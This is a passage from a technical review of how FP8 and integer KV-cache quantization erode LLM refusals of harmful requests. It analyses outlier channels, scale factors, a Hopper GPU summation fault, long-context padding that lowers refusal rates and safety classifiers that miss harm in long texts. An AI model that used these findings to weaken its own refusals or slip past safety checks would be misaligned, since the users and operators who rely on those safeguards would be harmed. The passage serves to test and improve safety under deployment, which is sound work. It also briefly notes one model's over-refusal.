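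With b bits and a shared scale factor, the step is R / (2ᵇ − 1), and the mean squared error is the step squared divided by 12. With its own scale factor, channel c has a step of R_c / (2ᵇ − 1), so its error is (R_c / R)² times the error with the shared one, whatever the number of bits. If R is 100, separate scale factors remove 99.75% of the error in safety channels with ranges of 5, but only 19% in safety channels with ranges of 90.

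This result requires evenly spaced steps and numbers that fall evenly within them. Qwen-2.5-7B's numbers don't seem to meet the second condition, even with integers. Going from 6 bits to 4 makes the steps 4.2 times larger, so the squared error should rise about 18 times. It rose 16 times in Llama-3.1-8B but only 6.5 times in Qwen. Many of Qwen's numbers probably already rounded to zero at 6 bits, so a larger step couldn't increase their error. This supports the idea that outliers make the step too large for smaller channels, but it also means the formula is least accurate for the model with the largest losses.

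FP8 does not meet the first condition at all, because its rounding steps grow with the size of the number. As long as the numbers stay in FP8's normal range, dividing a channel by a different scale factor before rounding leaves its percentage error roughly the same. If the old and new factors differ by a power of two, the error doesn't change. Giving channels separate scale factors should therefore remove very little FP8 error, wherever the safety channels are.

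FP8 also changes which safety channels are most at risk. Integer quantization harms safety channels that are separate from the outliers, because the step size they share with the outliers is too coarse for them. FP8 preserves precision in those channels, but the largest absolute errors fall in safety channels that coincide with outliers. A model that does badly with 4-bit integers may therefore do well with FP8, or the reverse.

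### Which channels matter in Qwen

Xu and colleagues rounded selected channels in Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer to 3-bit integers, left everything else at 16 bits, and counted how many of the 515 AdvBench refusals disappeared.

| Channels rounded | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| All | 427 (82.9%) |
| All except the largest 5% | 387 (75.1%) |
| Largest 5% | 83 (16.1%) |
| Random 5% | 0 |
| Smallest half | 0 |

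Most of the damage comes from channels outside the top 5%, which fits the idea that outliers make the rounding step too coarse for the other channels. This interpretation assumes that the step was still based on the whole layer when only some channels were rounded, which the paper doesn't specify. But the largest 5% of channels matter far more than a random 5%, so Qwen's refusals seem to depend on both outliers and medium-sized channels.

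The last row is the least reassuring for FP8 because rounding the outlier channels alone removed 83 refusals, and FP8's absolute errors are largest in those channels. Its absolute errors are smallest in the smallest channels, and rounding those to 3 bits did not reduce Qwen's refusals. Three-bit rounding is harsher than even E5M2, but here it affected only one layer, whereas an FP8 cache affects all of them. Outlier channels are therefore a plausible cause of Qwen's losses under FP8, though testing this directly would require keeping those channels at 16 bits and storing the rest in FP8.

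The geometric account is weaker for models whose safety channels coincide entirely with outliers. PCR should be close to zero for such a model, but the lowest PCR among the eleven models is 50%. Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about the overlapping channels, calling them "already well-resolved" in the method section but saying in the conclusion that the shared scale factor crushes them. If the channels are well resolved, the account explains why separate scale factors don't help, but not why the model loses refusals.

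The team also measured rounding error along the refusal direction, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. With 3-bit rounding, this error was 7.50 in Qwen's most sensitive layer and 0.91 in Mistral-7B's, a ratio of 8.2. Most of that gap comes from Qwen's larger total error (131.7 against 29.2). Relative to total error, the error along the refusal direction was only about 1.8 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral-7B.

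The paper also doesn't explain how the team converted between the vectors it compared. The refusal direction came from the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer, while the rounding error was in the keys and values. In both models, the keys and values differ in length from the residual stream, so comparing them requires some conversion.

### What scale factors can and can't fix

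Calibration can't lower FP8's 6.25% limit on rounding error, but it can keep numbers inside the range where the limit holds. If the operator leaves the scale factor at 1.0, any key or value above 448 overflows, and the result depends on the software. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, shows one implementation converting 1,000 to 448 and another to NaN, the code for an invalid result. The common FP8 specification allows both.

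A NaN spreads through every sum that includes it, so the operator would probably notice it quickly. Clipping to 448 is easier to miss. It shrinks a key of 600 by a quarter, which is four times the usual limit on rounding error. Keys of 500 and 600 both become 448, so the difference between them in that channel no longer affects attention.

The calibration example in vLLM's manual runs 512 conversations from a public chat dataset, each up to 2,048 tokens long, through the model to fix one scale factor per tensor. These scale factors should cover ordinary conversations. Unusual text in a jailbreak could still produce larger keys, which could overflow. This risk is an inference, but including harmful prompts in the calibration set would be an easy precaution.

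SGLang and older versions of vLLM use only one scale factor per tensor, which matters less for FP8 than for integers. E4M3's largest value, 448, is 28,672 times its smallest normal value. If an outlier of 100 is scaled to 448, every number above about 0.0035 keeps its full relative precision. Using more scale factors per tensor would help only with smaller numbers.

Calibrated scale factors for every channel didn't preserve all of Qwen's refusals in the AMD test. This may be because they don't remove the coarse steps near the top of FP8's range, which seem to be the problem for Qwen.

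### Does the error budget change with model size?

A model can absorb some rounding error before its refusals change. Xu and colleagues model this with a refusal margin, m, and random noise of typical size σ. They calculate the probability that the noise changes whether the model refuses a prompt as Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger model could have more noise, a wider margin, or both, so size alone doesn't determine this probability.

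Rounding noise could be greater in models with more layers. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen-2.5-72B has 80. If every layer added the same amount of independent noise, the total would grow with the square root of the depth and be about 1.7 times as large in the 72B model. For a prompt with a margin of three times the 7B model's noise, the chance of a flip would rise from 0.1% in the 7B model to 3.8% in the 72B model.

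But errors don't seem to add up this simply. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost 89.5% of its refusals on the team's prompts when they rounded the first seven of its 32 layers to 3 bits, but only 60.5% when they rounded all 32. In Qwen-2.5-72B, rounding the first 40 layers also did slightly more damage than rounding all 80. Some of this may be an artefact, since WildGuard sometimes counts garbled text as refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, most of the damage came from the first layer alone, which suggests that one very sensitive layer can matter more than the number of layers.

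Larger models might also have larger outliers, which would increase FP8's absolute errors. Xu and colleagues don't report outlier sizes, but their error measurements allow a rough estimate. With 8-bit integers and one scale factor per token, the mean squared error should be about (range/255)²/12, so the typical range is about 255 × √(12 × mean squared error).

| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error at 8 bits | Implied typical range |
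|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 0.0004 | 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7B | 0.0140 | 105 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.0006 | 22 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24B | 0.0003 | 15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 0.0007 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72B | 0.0006 | 22 |

These estimates do not increase with model size. Qwen-2.5-7B has a typical range about five times that of the other models. The estimates are averages over layers and over keys and values, so they could hide an extreme channel in a single layer.

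The Qwen-2.5-72B estimate is the least certain because Xu and colleagues describe the model's set-up inconsistently. They write that it had a separate scale factor for each channel, but also that the set-up was identical to the 7B model's, which they describe elsewhere as having a scale factor for each token. If each channel did have its own scale factor, the low error doesn't show that the 72B model has smaller outliers.

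The largest gap in the evidence is that Xu and colleagues didn't measure refusal margins at any model size. A larger model may recognise harmful requests more reliably and refuse them by a wider margin. Comparing the first-token margin at 16 bits and at FP8 would show roughly how much the FP8 cache reduces it.

Accuracy tests provide only indirect evidence about the effect of model size. Kurtić and colleagues say that larger models tend to be more robust to quantization. In their reasoning tests, an FP8 cache preserved more than 98% of the 16-bit accuracy in a 30B Qwen model and more than 99% in MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200B parameters. The two models come from different families, and the difference between their results is too small to show an effect of size.

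SGLang's manual also reports that large models tolerate lower precision better, but its evidence is for 4-bit floating point. On a difficult mathematics test, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 35% at 4 bits, while Qwen3-235B fell from 77% to 60%. With FP8, GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher than at 16 bits and Qwen3-235B slightly lower, so the larger model did not have the advantage it had at 4 bits.

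## Whether larger caches and longer contexts add to the loss

An FP8 cache helps operators most when it is large, but the refusal tests used short prompts. If rounding does more damage as the cache grows, those tests understate the risk in production. A cache can grow because the model stores more numbers for each token or because the context contains more tokens, and these may affect refusal differently.

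### More bytes per token

The cache for one token takes up this many bytes:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. KV heads are the attention heads that have their own keys and values, and several query heads often share one KV head. The head dimension is the number of channels in each head. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token.

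| Model | Layers | KV heads | Head dimension | Per token at 16 bits | 131,072 tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 64 | 32 KiB | 4 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 128 | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8 | 128 | 320 KiB | 40 GiB |

FP8 halves these sizes, so it frees 20 GiB for every full-length conversation with the 70B model. In Report 145, Kadadekar puts the 1B model's cache at about 0.5 MB per token, roughly 16 times too high. The error exaggerates the memory savings but doesn't affect the refusal results.

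Storing more bytes per token doesn't make a single attention step less accurate. Each head computes its scores from its own keys, so the error in a score doesn't depend on how many other heads the model has. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, which stores 56 KiB per token according to its published configuration, and Gemma-2-9B, which stores 336 KiB, slightly more than Llama-3.1-70B. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 90.3% of its AdvBench refusals and Gemma lost 0.2%. The two models differ in many ways besides cache size, but a large cache per token evidently doesn't make a model fragile.

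Extra layers could still matter, because they give errors more chances to build up. So could extra tokens.

### The accumulation hypothesis

With a fixed scale factor, the server rounds each key once, when storing it, so a key from the start of a conversation is just as accurate 50,000 tokens later. The accumulation hypothesis is about how the rounding error affects later calculations.

*KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) describes how rounding errors in the cache build up across layers and tokens. Attention in one layer reads rounded keys and values, so its output is slightly wrong. The next layer computes its own keys and values from that output, so these are already slightly wrong before the server rounds them. Later tokens then read them from the cache. *MixKVQ* (2025), which proposes a mixed-precision cache, argues that an error too small to matter for one token or layer can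 become substantial over thousands of tokens.

Many long-context tests compute the whole prompt at full precision and then round the cache, so they miss any errors that build up while the prompt is being processed. Muller and colleagues instead rounded the cache after each block of text and computed later blocks from the rounded cache. They found that errors in Qwen3-4B's attention output built up as the text grew longer.

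The order of the calculations limits this build-up when the text is fixed. Keys in the first layer depend only on the token and its position. Keys in the second layer depend on the first layer's cache, and so on. An error can therefore be compounded by rounding at most once per layer, or 32 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 times in Llama-3.1-70B, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds more errors within each layer, and these partly cancel when attention averages over many tokens.

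Text that the model generates has no such limit. If rounding changes one generated token, every layer receives a different input at the next step, and the rest of the answer may change too. Long answers are therefore probably more vulnerable to accumulated rounding error than long prompts.

The accuracy losses in *KVarN* don't consistently grow with answer length, though. With KIVI, the published 2-bit cache method, Phi-4-14B lost 4.4 points on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems where its answers averaged about 12,000 tokens. It lost 10.5 points on MATH500, where its answers averaged about 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B lost 5.6 points on AIME24 and 4.8 on MATH500. These results don't support the hypothesis that loss accumulates over longer answers, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the tests differ in difficulty and AIME24 has only 30 problems.

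There is also reason to doubt that 2-bit results carry over to FP8. Muller and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from key vectors with the wrong length rather than the wrong direction. FP8 rounds each channel up or down by a few percent, so the effects on length should mostly cancel unless one outlier channel dominates the vector. Clipping is an exception because it only shortens keys.

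### Filler before a harmful request

Kadadekar tested the accumulation hypothesis on the two Llama models by placing harmless text before each safety prompt. Each length was tested with 250 prompts. The table gives the share of acceptable answers.

| Tokens of filler | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 bits | FP8 | Llama-3.2-3B, 16 bits | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 45.6% | 46.4% | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| 512 | 40.4% | 43.4% | 71.0% | 67.6% |
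| 1,024 | 36.6% | 37.4% | 67.8% | 72.6% |
| 2,048 | 33.2% | 33.6% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

FP8 did not fall further behind as the filler grew, which it should have done if errors accumulated. The 1B model scored slightly higher under FP8 at every length, and the 3B model scored lower under FP8 at the two shorter lengths and higher at the two longer ones. An analysis of variance found no sign that the gap between precisions depends on length (p = 0.97 for the 1B model and 0.54 for the 3B).

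Context length had a larger effect than precision. As the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the 1B model's score at 16 bits fell by 12.4 points, while the 3B model's rose by 9. Kadadekar suggests that the smaller model has trouble tracking a longer context and that the larger one settles into a tone that favours refusal, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

The test left out Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the clearest losses on short prompts. It also combined refusal with other behaviour, because 100 of the 250 prompts measure social bias or truthfulness.

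The test also couldn't detect a small trend. In the 1B model, the loss from FP8 grew by 0.8 points for each additional 1,000 tokens. The published intervals imply an uncertainty of about 6 points either way if the 16-bit and FP8 answers are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both precisions used the same prompts, but the test could still easily miss an extra loss of 1 point per 1,000 tokens. If such a loss continued linearly, it would reach 32 points at 32,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that it exists or would continue, but a flat result up to 2,048 tokens is a poor basis for ruling it out.

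Xu and colleagues tested contexts of up to 8,192 tokens with a simulated 4-bit cache. They placed encyclopaedia passages on subjects such as papermaking and tides before 100 AdvBench prompts and measured a new 16-bit baseline at each length. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 91% to 100% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 1.5% to 13.8%. The losses did not rise steadily as the added text grew longer. They conclude that the model matters more than cache length.

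The Qwen result is weak evidence about the effect of length because the model had already lost nearly all its refusals without filler. Mistral had more room to get worse, but it refused only about 63 of the 100 prompts at 16 bits, so its range represents one to nine lost refusals. Xu and colleagues call these rates consistent with the 15.2% that Mistral lost without filler, but the lowest rate, one refusal lost out of 65, has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 8.2%, which excludes 15.2%. Filler may even have reduced the loss at that length, though picking out the lowest of several results exaggerates the difference.

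A more useful experiment would test Qwen-2.5-7B with an E4M3 cache on prompts with filler, which neither study did. With that cache, the model lost 7 of its 99 refusals on short prompts, which leaves plenty of room for the loss to grow or shrink.

### The Hopper fault

Accuracy tests have shown one severe failure that depends on context length. Kübler and colleagues asked a model to retrieve a fact hidden in 128,000 tokens of text. On a Hopper GPU, the model succeeded 91% of the time with a BF16 cache and 13% of the time with an FP8 cache.

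The cause was the way the GPU added numbers, not the rounding of the stored keys and values. An attention score is a sum of one product per channel, usually at most 128 products. The weighted average of the values has one term per token, so with a context of 128,000 tokens the GPU must add 128,000 terms.

According to Hopper's documentation, these FP8 sums accumulate in 32-bit precision, but in practice the running total is less precise. This matters because rounding can discard small additions. Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits and its running total is 100. Adding 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. After a thousand such additions the total should be 500, but the calculator still shows 100.

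The repair adds the terms in short groups, then adds each subtotal to a true 32-bit total. In the example, a hundred terms of 0.4 make a subtotal of 40, which is large enough to change the total. This raised retrieval in FP8 to 89%, close to the original 91%. Blackwell, the next generation of NVIDIA GPUs, doesn't need the repair.

The repair slows prefill. In one small model with a head dimension of 256, the part of prefill time that grows with the square of the prompt length was about 1.6 times as large as in BF16. Operators can turn the repair off in vLLM to regain speed, though vLLM's developers recommend extensive accuracy testing first. An operator who turns it off on Hopper, or who runs an older version, could still encounter the fault.

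This failure concerns retrieval, and nobody seems to have measured refusal on the faulty software. A model that can't read its context properly might overlook an instruction to refuse, but it might also fail to find the material it needs to comply. The fault shows that an FP8 server can work normally on short prompts and fail badly on long ones. The refusal studies couldn't have detected this fault, because none of their FP8 tests ran on Hopper GPUs or used prompts this long.

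### Long-context accuracy after the repair

Results with the repaired software are much better. On a test that asks for specific items from a long conversation, Llama-3.3-70B with FP8 attention and an FP8 cache kept 97% to 98% of its 16-bit score, averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B kept its full average score up to a million tokens.

Two other models did less well. On Hopper, Qwen3-30B kept 94% to 98% of its 16-bit score at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, and the gap was clearer at the longest lengths. Its 16-bit scores also varied erratically with length, so the gap may be partly noise. Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different attention routine, scored slightly lower under FP8 at every length. Kübler and colleagues consider that drop systematic and recommend calibrated scale factors for models that behave this way. A drop at every length suggests a constant loss from FP8 more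 than one that grows with context.

Other accuracy studies also don't show that FP8 loses much more accuracy on longer inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) compared FP8 models with BF16 ones on NoCha, a set of true and false claims about novels. The odds of a correct answer under FP8, relative to BF16, were 0.91 times as high on texts beyond 75,000 tokens as on shorter ones, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.10. This doesn't establish an extra loss on long texts, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The comparison also covers quantized models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantizing the cache.

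NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports that a 4-bit floating-point cache reduces accuracy by less than 1%, including on a test with 64,000 tokens. NVIDIA sells the hardware that supports this format, so independent confirmation would be useful. If the result holds for other models, losses under FP8 are less likely to accumulate severely, at least for accuracy.

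### Refusal beyond 32,000 tokens

Refusal can change in long contexts even when precision stays the same. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its original rate according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. The team used hosted services, so it couldn't control or compare numerical precision.

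These changes may not be due to safety training. Grok's performance on harmless tasks also dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A long-context test therefore needs harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

Hidden harmful requests seem harder for models to refuse than open ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of a harmful goal through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and asked models to combine them. Most models refused when the context stated the goal outright, but refusal dropped sharply when they had to infer it, and often dropped further as the context grew.

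This suggests that length could increase FP8's effect even if errors don't accumulate. Suppose a word that makes a request harmful scores 6 points higher than each filler token, so it gets e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of one filler token. It then gets half of the attention among 400 filler tokens and 4.8% among 8,000. If FP8 lowers its score by 0.53, as in the earlier example of an outlier channel, those shares fall to 37% and 2.9%. The extra text reduces the word's share far more than the rounding does. But if that leaves the model close to complying, a rounding error that was harmless in a short prompt could change its answer.

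Nobody seems to have published a comparison of refusal under 16-bit and FP8 serving with contexts of 32,000 tokens or more. Such a comparison would need to test both precisions at every length, because comparing a long FP8 run with a short 16-bit run would not separate the effect of length from the effect of rounding.

Long prompts might also cause the judge, WildGuard, to miss harmful material. *LongGuard* (2026) found that safety classifiers do this in long texts. In one test, the share of unsafe texts they detected fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000 when the added text was harmless. When the unsafe passage was repeated instead, they still detected about 67%, so dilution caused most of the decline. Testers can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the harmful request and the answer.

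### Long answers, conversations and distant instructions

The refusal studies mostly stopped each answer at 256 tokens. Xu and colleagues checked 50 AdvBench prompts with a limit of 512 tokens and got the same labels, which suggests that the shorter limit is enough for ordinary chat models that refuse in their first sentence. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, and rounding could change any of those tokens and the text that follows.

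Kübler and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-Thinking on mathematics, science and coding problems that often took tens of thousands of tokens to answer. FP8 lowered its average accuracy by only one or two points, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model can correct a mistake in the middle of a calculation and still reach the right answer. These tests don't show whether it would also return to a refusal after starting to reason towards compliance.

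Long conversations are nearly as poorly covered. The longest test of refusal with an FP8 cache had five turns, whereas Kadadekar notes that real conversations can last 10 to 100 turns. Kadadekar recommends at least 400 conversations for a follow-up, because the original 100 conversations were too few to distinguish a loss of a few points from chance.

The position of safety instructions may matter most for commercial services. An operator's system prompt usually comes at the very start of the context, so a long conversation pushes it further from the latest request. Both filler tests put the harmless text before the harmful request, so the request was right next to the answer. In the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, padding placed before the task reduced performance less than padding placed after it. The safety prompt that cut Mistral's losses from 15.2% to 0.6% also had no long conversation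 after it. It might work less well with 30,000 tokens between it and the request, and an FP8 cache might weaken it further, but no published test has measured either effect with the cache precision as the only difference.

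## Whether a result carries over to other model families and sizes

The largest model with published refusal rates under an FP8 cache seems to be Qwen-2.5-7B, which Xu and colleagues tested. An operator serving a 32B or 70B model will rarely find a refusal test of that model with an FP8 cache, and has to rely on a result from a smaller model or another family, which may not transfer.

The integer experiments give some idea of how risky that is, because Xu and colleagues put eleven models through much the same rounding.

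### Three families at two sizes

The table gives the share of AdvBench refusals that each model lost.

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Lost at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
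| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |

In every pair, the larger model kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits, while the smaller one lost between 17% and 81%. The contrast was sharpest for Qwen. The 72B model lost one of its 514 refusals at 4 bits but 98.4% of them at 2 bits, more than the 7B model did, so the extra size only lowered the bit width at which the model lost most of its refusals.

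The gap is smaller on HarmBench. At 4 bits, Yi-1.5-9B lost 16 of 141 refusals and Yi-1.5-34B lost 16 of 162. At 3 bits, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 31 of 214 (14.5%), compared with 1.2% on AdvBench.

Models in the same family also differ in more than size. The Mistral pair is the worst match. The 7B model is version 0.2, from 2023, and the 24B model came out in January 2025. The newer model refuses far more readily, so it probably has fewer borderline decisions for rounding to upset. Two other results suggest that this matters more than size:

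- The safety system prompt that made Mistral-7B refuse more readily also cut its losses at 4 bits almost to the 24B model's level.
- Mixtral-8x7B, a 46.7B model from about the same time as Mistral-7B, refused 72.7% of AdvBench and lost 10.6% of those refusals at 4 bits. On HarmBench it lost 12 of 120 refusals even at 8 bits, the highest 8-bit rate of the eleven models, though it also gained 8.

Mixtral is an imperfect comparison because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its extra parameters are in parallel blocks outside attention, and each token passes through only a few of those blocks.

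The two Qwen models belong to the same release and refuse almost equally often, but the 72B model may have been rounded with finer scale factors. With KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale factor, Qwen-2.5-7B's losses at 4 bits fell from 90.3% to 13.8%. Finer scale factors could therefore explain much of the gap between 7B and 72B, though probably not all of it.

That leaves the two Yi models as the cleanest comparison between sizes, since they come from the same release, have similar refusal rates and have no known difference in rounding. The larger model did better on AdvBench, but at 4 bits the difference was only 17 refusals, with the larger model losing 9 and the smaller one losing 26.

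Being larger helps a model less when the scale factors are coarser. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues rounded every layer to 3 bits with a single scale factor per layer and used their own 63 prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Family | Lost by the smaller model | Lost by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 40 of 48 (83%) | 25 of 52 (48%) |
| Mistral | 23 of 38 (61%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
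| Yi-1.5 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |

In a separate set of results, the loss for Qwen-2.5-72B is 88.9%, slightly above the 7B model's, and Xu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Either way, large models that appear almost unaffected by one 3-bit scheme lose around half or more of their refusals under another. vLLM also uses one scale factor per tensor by default. But FP8 is much less sensitive to the choice of scale factor than integer formats are, so these losses are a poor guide to how an FP8 cache would affect a 72B model.

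### Where the damage is concentrated

Xu and colleagues also rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits to find the most sensitive one in each model.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost from rounding it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1st of 28 | 68.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5th of 80 | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4th of 32 | 34.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 15th of 40 | 8.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32nd of 48 | 23.5% |
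| Yi-1.5-34B | 28th or 33rd (the tables disagree) | 8.7% |

Rounding any one of 12 layers in Mistral-7B, or any one of 33 in Yi-1.5-9B, removes more than 10% of the model's refusals. No single layer has that effect in the 24B Mistral or the 34B Yi. At each size, Qwen has one layer that is very sensitive to rounding, but its position differs between the two sizes.

A repair that works on the small model may fail on the large one. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits restored most of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. In the 72B model, rounding the first layer alone eliminated only 2.8% of refusals, while rounding the first five eliminated 55.6%, so the same repair would protect the wrong layers. Kübler and colleagues explain that vLLM now lets operators exempt chosen layers from FP8, but operators would have to find the sensitive layers again for each model.

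The two Qwen models also seem to fail for different reasons. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the outlier channels of the most sensitive layer, the 7B model lost 31.2% of its refusals and the 72B model lost 3.8%, or 2 of 52. If FP8 harms Qwen-2.5-7B mainly through its outlier channels, as its error pattern suggests, an FP8 cache should do much less damage at 72B. Nobody has tested this prediction, which is based entirely on experiments with integer rounding.

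### Different families at about the same size

A test on one model is a poor guide to models of similar size from other families. Among the bit widths tested, from highest to lowest, Qwen-2.5-7B first loses more than 10% of its refusals at 6 bits, Mistral-7B at 4, Yi-1.5-9B and DeepSeek-7B at 3, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at 2. The Qwen figure comes from the team's own prompts and the others from AdvBench. OLMo-2-7B, the model from outside the families used to develop the team's method, just crosses the 10% threshold at 3 bits, losing 6 of 56 refusals on the team's prompts.

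Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7% at 3 bits, but four of the other five AdvBench models lost 17% to 81%. A tester who judged Llama's loss acceptable and approved 3-bit caches for all six models on that basis would have been wrong about those four, though right about Gemma.

The ranking of families also changes with bit width. Gemma lost the fewest AdvBench refusals of the six at 4 bits and the most at 2 bits. The rank correlation between losses at the two widths is about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. These results are from integer quantization, so they are weak evidence about FP8.

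Across families, even a large difference in size may not predict which model loses more refusals. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model in the study at 3.8B, lost 4.8% of its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits. Mistral-7B and the 46.7B Mixtral both lost more than twice that share.

At 8 bits, a null result from one of the six models would have carried over reasonably well to the other five, since none of the six lost more than 2.7% on AdvBench. But this is mostly because nearly every model passes at 8 bits, so it doesn't show that one model's result helps predict another's.

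Nobody knows how many model families refuse fewer harmful requests when served with an E4M3 cache. The published refusal tests of these caches cover three families (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3), and models from one of them stopped refusing some plainly harmful requests. Even if the three were a random sample, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate among families of anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

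### Is Qwen 2.5 a special case?

Most of the unfavourable results for FP8 caches involve Qwen 2.5 models. In Kadadekar's Report 145, Qwen2.5-1.5B was the one model that narrowly missed the equivalence margin on overall safety. Under E4M3, the 1.5B and 7B models each had a net loss of six refusals on 100 AdvBench prompts. The nearly fivefold difference in parameters had no visible effect, but samples this small could easily miss a real one.

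In *FP8 KV-Cache on Intel® Arc™ Pro B70*, Mittal, Tao and Uppuluri tested FP8 caches in ten models from 1B to 72B on RULER, a set of long-context tasks that does not measure safety. According to a published summary of their results, eight models lost almost no performance, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B suffered "major degradation". This is a Qwen 2.5 model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek's 70B model of the same kind, built on Llama, was among the eight.

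That comparison suggests that the Qwen base may explain the decline, since the retraining was similar in both cases. But the models also differ tenfold in size, and the summary lists ordinary Qwen models among those with almost no loss. The other model that declined, Gemma-3-1B, is unrelated to Qwen.

Part of the pattern comes from which models researchers chose to test. The vLLM test included Qwen but no Llama or Gemma model, so it can't show that Qwen is unusual under FP8. Only Kadadekar has compared refusals across families with the same FP8 set-up. In that work, Qwen stood out for lost refusals in Report 145 and for over-refusal in Report 152, where it lost no refusals of harmful requests.

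A plausible cause is the learned constant that Qwen 2.5 models add to each channel of every key. A large constant in a few channels would produce outliers, consistent with the unusually wide range of values in Qwen-2.5-7B's cache. Qwen's developers removed these constants in the next generation, Qwen3, and normalised the queries and keys instead. But the constants can't fully explain the result, because Qwen-2.5-72B has them too and kept nearly all its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits.

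The weakness is probably real, but it seems limited to the smaller Qwen 2.5 models. It affects more than refusal, since Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost accuracy on knowledge questions in Report 145. The newer Qwen3.5-27B shows little sign of it in accuracy tests. Kübler and colleagues found that an FP8 cache with FP8 attention changed its scores on reasoning benchmarks by at most 0.7 points.

### How pooling can hide a failing family

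If model families respond differently to FP8, an analysis that combines them can find no overall change even though one family has changed. Suppose a study sends 500 harmful prompts to one model from each of five families, and each model refuses 450 at 16 bits. If four of the models refuse slightly more prompts under FP8 and the fifth refuses fewer, the total number of refusals could stay the same.

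| | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families A to D, each | 5 | 11 | +1.2 points |
| Family E | 30 | 6 | −4.8 points |
| All five pooled | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The pooled result passes the equivalence test, but family E clearly fails it when tested alone. Across all families, the odds ratio is exactly 1, and the 90% interval for the change in the refusal rate is about 0.7 points either side of zero, well inside the 3-point margin. Family E lost 6.7% of its original refusals, and its interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a fall of 6.8. Adding more families like A to D would make the pooled estimate more precise but would not reduce family E's loss of refusals.

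Similarly, pooling all three models in Report 145 on the AdvBench and JailbreakBench prompts gives 20 refusals lost and 13 gained. A split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. The pooled total hides Qwen's one-sided result of 13 lost and none gained.

The criteria that Banterhearts set for a study at 7B to 72B require at least 95% of the individual comparisons to pass, as well as the pooled test. This gives some protection against a pooled result that hides a failure in one family. But five families and four prompt sets make 20 comparisons, so one may fail. A family that refused less often on HarmBench, but on no other prompt set, could still be covered by a favourable certificate.

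### Newer models

Nearly all the refusal results for low-precision caches come from models released in 2023 and 2024, except those for Mistral-Small-24B, which is slightly newer. For more recent models between 7B and 70B, researchers have measured how much a low-precision cache changes predictions, but apparently not how it affects refusal.

localbench, in *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, ran four such models in llama.cpp, a program for running models on local machines. The test compared token predictions made with a 16-bit cache and with integer caches, over about 250,000 tokens of text. Its measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For scale, shifting an even choice between two tokens to 61–39 gives a divergence of about 0.025, and shifting it to 72–28 gives about 0.11.

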